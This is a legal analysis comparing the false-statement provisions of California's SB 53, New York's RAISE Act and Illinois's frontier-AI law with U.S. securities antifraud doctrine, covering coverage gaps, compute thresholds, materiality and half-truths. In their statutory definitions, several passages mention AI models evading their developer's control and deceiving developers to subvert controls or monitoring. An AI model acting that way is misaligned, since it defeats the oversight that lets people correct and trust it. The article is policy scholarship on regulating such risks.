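# False-statement provisions in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, compared with securities antifraud law

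## What the AI statutes make developers publish, and how securities law polices company statements

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) require companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements on the subject. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in March 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely, often word for word.

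Since 1933, federal securities law has prohibited companies from misleading the people who buy their shares and bonds. Congress, regulators and courts have since added rules on what a company must disclose, how specific its disclosures must be, and who checks them. The AI statutes also prohibit false statements, but they contain few rules of this kind.

### Who the AI statutes cover

Both statutes define a *foundation model* as an AI model that learns from a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, like the models behind today's chatbots. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total, so an existing foundation model can become a frontier model through further training.

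A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the serious duties fall only on large frontier developers. New York's codified text, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), uses the same two thresholds. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the state's definitions.

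Both laws then define *catastrophic risk*. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its deployment of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
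- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. It would not cover a model that contributed to a thousand deaths, each in an unconnected incident, or a model that only provided information anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

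### What developers publish, and what they send to the state

The central document is the *frontier AI framework*. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one on its website. Several companies had such documents before any law required them, under names like Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how these documents change over time, covers twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. What SB 53 adds is a list of ten topics, and the framework must describe how the developer approaches each:

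1. incorporating national, international and industry standards;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
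6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model calls for new disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against tampering or theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance to make sure that all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the developer's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

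The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same ten topics and adds that the description must be "in detail". In both states the developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The framework describes a company's general practice, while a *transparency report* covers a particular model. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers need to include only a website, a way to make contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside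 evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that often accompanies a new model. SB 53 encourages, but expressly does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

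Other documents go only to the state. Large frontier developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. A developer in California can set a different reasonable schedule by writing to the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill text for the rewritten RAISE Act, requires the office to agree to any different schedule.

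All frontier developers, large or not, must also report *critical safety incidents*. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York's bill allows 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

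State officials can compare a company's published framework with what it told the state in private. Outside readers cannot, because public-records laws in both states exempt the incident reports and the internal-use summaries.

### Developers set their own standard

These duties don't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. They require a developer to write about the ten topics and to comply with its own framework once it has published it. One topic is how the developer approaches the use of third-party assessors, and on a literal reading, a developer that wrote "we seldom use them" would meet that requirement. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) rates SB 53 against a set of AI governance principles and gives it two out of five on governance, because the law only requires large developers to describe what they do.

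Both states first considered stricter bills. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have regulated frontier models to prevent catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened the expert group whose work led to the disclosure approach. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The rewritten act does not include that ban.

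The case for leaving standards to developers rests on the speed of AI development and the developers' expertise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that lawmakers should begin by mandating transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge and that their disclosures can give later lawmakers evidence. Critics mostly object to the lack of verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, grants that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but finds no systematic way to verify that they keep them.

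The speed of AI development is a good reason not to write a fixed safety threshold into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave open how much a developer must disclose. A legislature can require a company to name its current tests without choosing them. The European Union already goes some way in this direction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give regulators frameworks that meet specified risk-management criteria. SB 53 still contains no minimum, though California may yet move too. On 18 November 2026, the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

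### Company statements under securities law

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that oversees the markets for stocks, bonds and other securities. It describes its mission as protecting investors, keeping markets fair and efficient, and helping companies raise capital. Its Division of Corporation Finance works to see that investors get *material* information, which roughly means information important enough to matter to their decisions.

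Most U.S. public companies must file an annual report with the SEC on Form 10-K, and a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains that the agency sets the topics and how companies must present the information. The company writes the report, and its chief executive and chief financial officer certify it. SEC staff review filings and may send comments, but the agency does not vouch for the filings' accuracy.

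The financial statements and the *risk factors* are the parts of the annual report that matter most for a comparison with AI. The financial statements follow a common set of accounting rules, and an independent accountant audits them. In the risk factors, Item 1A, the company describes in prose the most significant risks to its business or its securities, generally in order of importance. According to the guide, companies in practice use this section to describe the risks themselves, not how they address them. Most of the ten topics in an AI framework, by contrast, concern what the developer does about risk. Risk factors are still the closest equivalent to a framework in a securities filing, which limits the comparison because narrative about risk has always been harder to check than audited figures.

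Three antifraud provisions do most of the work when a company's statements turn out to be wrong:

- *Rule 10b-5* applies to any person and covers false statements of material fact, misleading omissions and fraudulent schemes in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. The government's online edition of federal regulations, the eCFR, prints it under the heading *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*.
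- *Section 11* of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of a security sue over errors in the registration statement, the document that a company files before it offers securities to the public, and it reaches the company, its directors, the underwriters who sold the offering, and the accountants and other experts who certified parts of the document.
- *Section 17(a)* of the same act applies to any person who commits fraud in the offer or sale of securities, including by obtaining money through a material misstatement.

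All three protect people who trade securities, and the typical injury is financial. Section 11, which covers false registration statements, measures damages by the difference between what the buyer paid and what the security was later worth. The AI statutes, by contrast, provide that a loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage. They are meant to protect the public at large, most of whom will never buy anything from the company or invest in it.

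The most useful difference in the wording of the three provisions concerns omissions. Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a) prohibit omitting a fact only when the statements made would be misleading without it. A company that says nothing about a subject does not violate that language. Section 11 also covers the omission of a material fact "required to be stated" in the registration statement. That phrase matters because detailed rules elsewhere list what the statement must contain.

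### The problem of vague statements

If a law punishes false statements but doesn't specify how much detail they must contain, companies can easily avoid penalties by being vague.

One developer might write in its framework that before every release it will run a named set of biology tests and withhold any model that scores above a stated level. Another might write that it evaluates relevant capabilities by appropriate methods and acts on the results where warranted. Both have described an approach to capability thresholds. If the first developer skips the tests once, it breaches its own framework, and any later claim that it complied is false. It is hard to imagine a record that would prove the same of the second developer. Each detail that a company adds to its framework gives the state more to enforce, and SB 53 gives the company nothing in exchange.

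California's statute lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't say how much detail is enough, so a court asked to penalize a company for insufficient detail would have no standard to apply. The state also penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document", and its attorney general could reasonably argue that a framework made of generalities does not describe anything. To support that argument, the attorney general could cite the Legislature's declaration that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary and its instruction that courts construe the act liberally.

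Existing frameworks show how much freedom developers have in writing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks vary substantially in scope and thresholds, and that they typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds common in aviation or nuclear power. Some of that surely reflects immature science, since nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. *Silent Revision* finds that readers often cannot tell from a developer's own account what it changed in a new version, which immature science does not explain. The study calls the share of material changes missing from that account the "silent revision rate" and concludes that these omissions make the documents hard to audit. SB 53 now requires a published justification for each material modification, though it does not require the developer to list what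 it modified.

Securities law leaves companies less room to be vague, at least about numbers. A company has to report its revenue as a figure, calculate it by common rules and let an auditor examine it, so it cannot just call its revenue satisfactory. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices that California has to make as it puts SB 53 into practice.

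## What the false-statement clause forbids, and what falls outside it

Developers largely decide how much detail goes into their frameworks, so the rule against misstating what they do matters a lot. California's rule, section 22757.12(e), contains two prohibitions and an exemption. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither prohibition applies to a good-faith statement that was reasonable under the circumstances.

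New York's rewritten RAISE Act uses almost exactly the same wording as California's clause, and Illinois adopted that wording too in July 2026. A weakness in California's clause is therefore usually a weakness in all three laws.

### Any statement, to anyone

The clause covers "a statement" without limiting where the developer makes it or who hears it, so the statement doesn't have to appear in a document that the law requires. Launch announcements, podcast interviews, and answers on customers' security questionnaires all count, as does the confidential summary of internal-use risks that the developer sends to California's Office of Emergency Services.

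Rule 10b-5, the broadest of the securities antifraud rules, requires a link to someone buying or selling a security. Private investors who sue under it must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, but it must show the link to trading. To enforce SB 53, California's attorney general doesn't have to prove any of these things. Suppose a developer tells a state's emergency planners that its newest model refuses every request for help with nerve agents, though its own tests showed otherwise. Nobody trades on the statement, and the planners may not believe it. Rule 10b-5 probably would not apply, but SB 53 would.

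That breadth suits a law meant to protect the general public. Most people a catastrophe would hurt have never read a system card, so requiring proof of reliance would defeat almost every case.

The clause applies only to the developer, which makes it narrower in this respect than Rule 10b-5, which applies to any person. An outside evaluator that misreports a test result doesn't violate the clause. If an executive lies on the company's behalf, the company may face a penalty under the clause, but the executive does not. Neither California nor New York included a rule for when an employee's words count as the company's. That could matter because AI researchers regularly discuss their employers' models on social media.

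### What the statement has to be about

The clause is limited mostly by its subject matter. It covers only "catastrophic risk", as the statute defines it, from the developer's own models. A developer therefore does not violate it by lying about whether its chatbot encourages self-harm, what it does with customers' data, or a rival's model.

The definition's exclusion for publicly available information also narrows the clause. A developer that falsely claimed its model won't explain a published method for making a toxin could argue that the claim didn't concern catastrophic risk. The state would answer that a claim about a safeguard concerns the *management* of catastrophic risk, regardless of what the model would have produced in response to that one request.

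A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", so a company that had denied any danger might also argue that it never made a statement about such a risk. This defense is weak because the denial is false only if a foreseeable and material risk exists, and in that case the definition applies.

The second prohibition, on statements about the framework, applies only to large frontier developers because only they must have one. A smaller developer that voluntarily publishes a framework and lies about following it probably violates the first prohibition, since following a safety framework is a way of managing catastrophic risk. The second prohibition is most useful for claims less directly connected to that risk, such as a false claim that the company completed its annual review of the framework.

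A large developer that fails to comply with its framework commits a violation even if it never says anything about the failure. The good-faith exemption applies only to the subdivision on false statements, so it does not cover that violation. A company that honestly and reasonably, but mistakenly, reported full compliance would escape a penalty for the report but not for the breach.

### Whether "materially" also governs "misleading"

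The phrase "materially false or misleading" can be read in two ways. "Materially" may modify both adjectives or only "false", in which case any misleading statement would be a violation, however unimportant the point. An attorney general who preferred the broader reading could cite the Legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally.

The narrower reading is much more likely to be right. An adverb in front of two joined adjectives normally modifies both. The wider reading would also have the strange result that a company could lawfully lie about a trivial detail but would break the law by misleading people about the same detail with a literally true statement.

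The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, the RAISE bill as introduced in 2025, prohibited statements that were "false or materially misleading". Because "materially" modifies only "misleading", the bill covered every false statement but required a misleading one to be material. New York dropped this wording when it adopted California's.

A violation has three materiality requirements. The statement must be materially false or misleading, it must concern a material risk, and the risk must be that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. None of the three state laws defines "material."

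### Smaller developers face no penalty under the act

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from misstating catastrophic risk, but its penalty provision, section 22757.15, applies only to large ones. A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue in the preceding year can therefore violate SB 53 without facing any penalty under it. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same gap. It lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty only where "a large frontier developer" makes a prohibited statement.

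The test is revenue, so these companies can be large by other measures. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet would fall below the threshold. Training can take a lot of money, and the 2025 New York bill's main definition of a frontier model covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in computing.

The prohibition still has some effect on smaller developers. SB 53 bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from retaliating against an employee responsible for catastrophic-safety work who reports a violation of the act to the attorney general. Such an employee at a start-up is protected when reporting a false safety claim, even though the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under the act for that claim. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, and some may apply to the same statement.

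California's lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a sensible reason to spare a start-up the work of writing a framework or assessing risks every quarter, but a poor reason to spare it a penalty for lying, because avoiding false statements takes very little effort. It also fits badly with the definition of a frontier developer, which covers only companies that train a model above the computing threshold.

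### Models below the computing threshold

The term "frontier model" leaves a larger gap, because developers apparently trained some of the most capable models with less computing than the 10^26-operation threshold. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance benchmarks.

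Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the company's figure includes the later stages of training, which both statutes count, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread (backslashN, 2026). Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall below the line by the statutes' method of counting.

Anthropic is presumably still a frontier developer. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one model above the line is enough to bring a company under the act. A commenter in the LessWrong thread guesses that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But the company's status doesn't turn its other models into frontier models. Imagine a large developer that has trained one model above the threshold and then releases another, Model B, below it. Each of the following statements is false:

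- *"Model B cannot help a novice make a pathogen."* The clause does not cover this, because Model B is not a frontier model.
- *"We have strong protections against theft of Model B's weights."* This is about managing risk, but the statutory definition ties catastrophic risk to a frontier model. The statement is probably outside the clause too.
- *"We test every model for weapons capabilities before release."* Suppose that the company skipped only Model B. The state could argue that the sentence describes how the company manages catastrophic risk in general and is false. The company would reply that it was true of every model the law covers.
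- *"We followed our framework when we released Model B."* This is the state's best case. The prohibition on statements about the framework does not contain the words "frontier models", and a company may have written its framework to cover everything it releases. The company could still argue that the act defines a framework as protocols for *catastrophic risks*, so whatever the document adds about other models is not part of it.

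The act does not require a transparency report for Model B either. If the company publishes a system card anyway, much of what it writes there about weapons or cyberattacks may fall outside the clause.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the clause covers, since neither state requires a developer to publish how much computing it used. The same LessWrong commenter had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, three times the threshold, but after Kaplan's disclosure thought that several of those models were probably below it. A state investigator would have to settle whether a model was covered before deciding whether a false sentence was illegal. New York's bill as introduced would have made large developers report the cost of their training computation to the attorney general every year, which would have given the state some indication of how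 much computing they used.

The gap may well grow. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's results to rapid algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. Reinforcement learning adds further capability. Radar Digital notes that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical results in pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. The statutes count the computing that reinforcement learning uses, not the capability it adds.

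A legislature could respond by defining frontier models by what they can do, which would follow the danger more closely but make the law harder to apply. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must weigh when it recommends changes to the definitions, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A computing threshold makes coverage easy for developers to predict, but hard for outsiders to verify as long as developers keep their figures private. The simplest repair would be to keep the threshold as the test for which companies the law covers and apply the false-statement clause to all of their foundation models.

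### How the wording changed

California had something close to that in July 2025. An earlier version of SB 53 took a different approach, protecting employees who reported that a developer had made false or misleading statements about its management of critical risk, according to *SB 53*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the July 2025 amendments that turned the bill into a transparency law.

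The July text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it, prohibited a "large developer" from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk its *foundation models* posed, or about how it managed that risk. A large developer was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. The clause also covered a large developer's smaller models, so it would have covered Model B. The text had no good-faith exemption and no separate prohibition on such statements about the framework.

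The bill's drafters narrowed it in September. By its hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could list more than a dozen changes that addressed opponents' concerns, including the good-faith exemption and the exclusion of foundation models below the computing threshold. The drafters also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted companies between those figures from penalties. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended further. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

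Some changes strengthened the bill. The final version added the prohibition on false statements about the framework and an express duty to comply with the framework. It also lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. But the final definition covers only harm from a single incident, while the July definition also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct."

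The drafters removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, but they did not apply the computing threshold to those provisions' definition of catastrophic risk, which covers foundation models of any size. An employee who reports that Model B poses a specific and substantial danger can therefore be legally protected, even though the false-statement clause does not stop the company from telling the public that Model B is safe. The Legislature seems to have assumed that models below the threshold would be less capable than the leading models, since its findings mention them only as a possible subject for future laws. Anthropic's figures from a little over a year later undercut that assumption.

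Closing the gap would take another bill. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*, 2025).

Under New York's RAISE bill as introduced, a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or regarding documents" that the act required. The attorney general would have had to prove knowledge, and the rule would not have covered remarks unconnected with a required document. California's clause is broader on both points. But the New York bill expressly covered omissions, while California's clause covers an omission only if it makes a statement misleading.

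The bill also set a standard of detail for applying its omissions rule. It required a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it, and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If a company had left out a procedure, the attorney general could have cited the requirement to include it. The current laws have no equivalent standard, so adding the word "omissions" to them would achieve much less.

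| Version | Whom it binds | Subject | Knowledge or good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, July 2025 draft | Large developers | Catastrophic risk from their foundation models, or its management | No exemption |
| California, as enacted | Frontier developers; large ones also for the framework | Catastrophic risk from frontier models, or its management; compliance with the framework | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
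| New York, as introduced in 2025 | Large developers | Anything in or regarding required documents, including omissions | Prohibits only knowing violations |
| New York, 2026 rewrite | Same as California | Same as California, for models with a link to New York | Same as California |
| Illinois, 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

New York's 2026 rewrite adds a limit that is not in the text of SB 53. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This hardly matters for a popular chatbot, but a developer could make a false statement about a model it trains and uses only in Texas without violating New York's clause.

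New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and separately penalizes false information in it. That penalty has no materiality requirement and no good-faith exemption. On a literal reading, New York is stricter about a wrong office address than about a wrong claim that a model can't help build a weapon. Although the details in the disclosure statement matter less to public safety, the difference can be defended because a company can check them but often can't be certain what its model can do.

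Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modeled on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats both prohibitions and the exemption, and keeps the 10^26 threshold. A different bill before the General Assembly would have made it a violation "to omit a material fact" from a certification a developer filed with the attorney general.

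The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duty to publish a framework and its audit requirement start only in 2028. In 2027, the prohibition on misstating compliance will depend on frameworks that companies have published for other reasons, including to comply with California's law.

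## When a statement is materially misleading

Without a statutory definition of "material", a court applying the false-statement clause will have to find a meaning elsewhere. Securities law is the obvious source, because federal judges have debated the word's meaning for half a century in cases about company statements. Their decisions would not bind a California court interpreting a California statute, but a judge with no precedent on AI would probably read them first.

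### The reasonable investor and the "total mix"

The basic test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board. National then proposed to acquire TSC's assets in exchange for its own securities, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. A shareholder sued, arguing that the statement left out facts about National's control of TSC and about how favorable the terms were.

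The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low because companies afraid of being sued over trifles would bury shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information", making it harder for them to decide. Under the Court's test, a fact is material only if it is substantially likely that it *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder who is choosing how to vote. The fact has to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it doesn't have to be important enough to change the vote.

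The total mix matters because a reader who already has the main fact may not need the details. TSC's shareholders knew about National's 34% stake and its five directors. The statement did not tell them that one of those directors chaired the board, but the Court did not find this omission so obviously important that a judge should decide the point without a trial. By the same reasoning, a system card that discloses that a model reached the developer's highest cyberattack threshold can probably leave out the score on one of the ten tests behind that finding. Leaving out the score would probably be materially misleading if the card didn't mention the threshold.

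The test is also objective. Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, points out that the words "foreseeable" and "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk let companies eliminate risks they can plausibly deem immaterial. The company will make that judgment first, but a court that followed *TSC* would decide materiality by what a reasonable reader would have thought, not by the company's own opinion.

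### Small probabilities of very large harms

Most facts about catastrophic risk concern events that will probably never happen. The main securities case on uncertain events is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Beginning in 1976, Basic held talks with a larger company that wanted to buy it, but it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. When the merger went ahead at $46 a share, shareholders who had sold earlier sued.

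Basic argued that merger talks aren't material until the two sides agree on price and structure, since early talks so often collapse. The Court rejected that rule and instead weighed how probable the event is and how much it would matter if it happened. A buyout effectively ends a small company's existence, so talks about one can be material early on even though most such talks fail.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI. A developer publishes an estimate that its new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of materially contributing to a biological attack in its first year, but its own risk team had estimated 1 in 1,000. Assume that such an attack would kill 20,000 people and do $50 billion in damage. Multiplying each probability by the harm gives the *expected* harm, the average result if the same situation occurred many times.

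| | Published estimate (1 in 100,000) | Internal estimate (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.2 | 20 |
| Expected damage | $500,000 | $50 million |

Both probabilities round to zero percent, but the false number hides almost 20 expected deaths. It is hard to see how a reasonable member of the public could find that unimportant.

A shareholder might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack unimportant. Even if the attack wiped out the developer, the expected loss would be 0.1% of the company's value, which is less than many shares move in a day. The balancing test that the Court adopted in *Basic* measures the event against "the totality of the company activity". That makes sense for investors, but the company's size does not reduce the harm to the 20,000 victims. The same false estimate could therefore be immaterial under Rule 10b-5 but material under SB 53.

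One objection is that this arithmetic has no lower limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth also comes to eight expected deaths, and a developer that had to discuss every such possibility would produce the avalanche that the Court warned about. The requirement that a catastrophic risk be "foreseeable" should exclude the most speculative cases. Beyond that, the balance is a way of thinking about materiality, and the Court rejected any rigid formula for it. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* notes that the decision leaves open how large the product of probability and magnitude has to be, and that juries may be biased by hindsight when they estimate how likely a past event was. That bias would be severe after an AI catastrophe. The attorney general can also sue when nothing has happened, and hindsight could then favor the developer, because a danger that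 never materialized looks smaller than it was.

The parties would rarely have a number like 1 in 1,000 to argue about, because researchers can't yet provide one. They could instead point to the company's conduct. In *Basic*, the Court suggested judging how probable a merger was by what people at the top of the company did, such as passing board resolutions, instructing investment bankers or negotiating in person. For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would be whether a test result led it to brief the board, add safeguards or delay a release. A company that postponed a launch for two weeks because of a result would struggle to argue that the result was trivial.

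The U.S. Supreme Court also said in *Basic* that a false statement is not materially misleading if the fact it misstates is insignificant. It rejected the appeals court's reasoning that a fact becomes material once a company denies it, because the fact makes the denial untrue. A developer that claims to have run 41 biology tests when it ran 40 has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the error is not material unless the missing test was important.

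### Whose judgment counts

The securities test specifies a person making a decision, either a shareholder voting or an investor buying or selling. The AI statutes don't specify whose decision a statement must affect, or what kind of decision. The California Legislature declared that developers' reporting should give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, and other findings in the act mention policymakers and consumers. New York's findings are nearly the same.

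The outcome of a case can depend on which reader is used to judge whether a statement is misleading. For example, a developer might report that its model gave volunteers no significant help in planning how to produce a pathogen, but not mention that it stopped each session after two hours, when a real attacker would have months.

A typical member of the *public* might read past the two-hour limit without seeing why it matters. The same reader would take a slogan like "safe for everyone" at face value. The public is the group the act most clearly protects, but it has no single decision comparable to a vote or a trade. The closest equivalents are whether to use the model and whether to demand stricter laws.

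An expert would immediately see why the time limit matters. Experts are also hard to fool, so they are a poor standard for judging advertising. They know that "no significant help" means no significant help compared with some baseline, and they discount slogans. If only their judgment counted, a developer could mislead everyone else with statements that no expert would believe.

Materiality could be judged from the perspective of a regulator, who has to decide, for example, whether to investigate or warn other agencies. That perspective should count for the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, because regulators are their intended readers. It works badly for public statements. Officials may already have an incident report that contradicts a company's blog post, so the post would not alter the total mix of information available to them, even if it badly misled everyone else.

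The *customer* is the weakest candidate. A hospital that buys access to a model wants to know whether the model works and who pays if it fails. Catastrophic risk falls mostly on people outside that contract, so a customer could rationally ignore it.

The most sensible approach would be to judge each statement by the audience the developer addressed. For public documents, the reasonable reader should be a member of the public with access to expert explanation, because people learn what is in a system card from researchers and journalists, much as investors learn what is in securities filings from analysts. By that standard, both the hidden time limit and the misleading slogan could be material.

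New York may be able to define materiality by rule, without waiting for a court. The New York State Senate's text of the rewritten RAISE Act authorizes the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules implementing the act, which would seem to include defining the term. SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power, so California judges will have to define it unless the Legislature amends the law.

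### Half-truths and silence

A developer can also mislead people without writing anything false. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) explains when federal securities law prohibits this. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents, although the SEC requires companies to describe known trends reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue. In 2018 Macquarie announced that its customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining. Its share price fell around 41%.

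In a suit by investors under Rule 10b-5, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the part of the rule on misleading statements covers *half-truths*, which are accurate as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification. It does not cover a *pure omission*, where the company says nothing on the subject. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents only that he had dessert, but makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it.

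The investors replied that readers know the SEC requires companies to disclose important trends, so they will take silence to mean that there are none. The Court rejected this argument because it would turn every missing disclosure into a half-truth. Section 11, the provision on registration statements, expressly covers the omission of facts "required to be stated", and those words would be redundant if every such omission were already a half-truth.

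The AI clause prohibits a misleading "statement", so a court would probably draw the same line. (The original RAISE Act also barred omissions in documents produced under it, as National Law Review notes.) Suppose that a developer runs twelve tests of whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon. The model scores below the developer's danger threshold on nine and above it on three. What the developer may publish depends on the wording:

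- *It publishes nothing about the tests.* This is a pure omission, and the false-statement clause does not apply.
- *"The model scored below our threshold on nine tests of biological capability."* Every word is true, but most readers will assume that there were nine tests. This is a half-truth, and almost certainly a material one.
- *"The model scored above our threshold on three of twelve tests. We think those three are unreliable, for the following reasons."* Readers have what they need to disagree. If the reasons are real, the statement is not misleading.

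If the developer in the first case ran the tests under its framework, it may still face a penalty, because its transparency report must summarize the results. In *Macquarie*, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly noted that the SEC can enforce its disclosure rules even where investors cannot sue over silence. The distinction between silence and a misleading statement therefore matters less under SB 53 than in investor lawsuits, because the attorney general can pursue both kinds of violation and the maximum penalty for each is the same.

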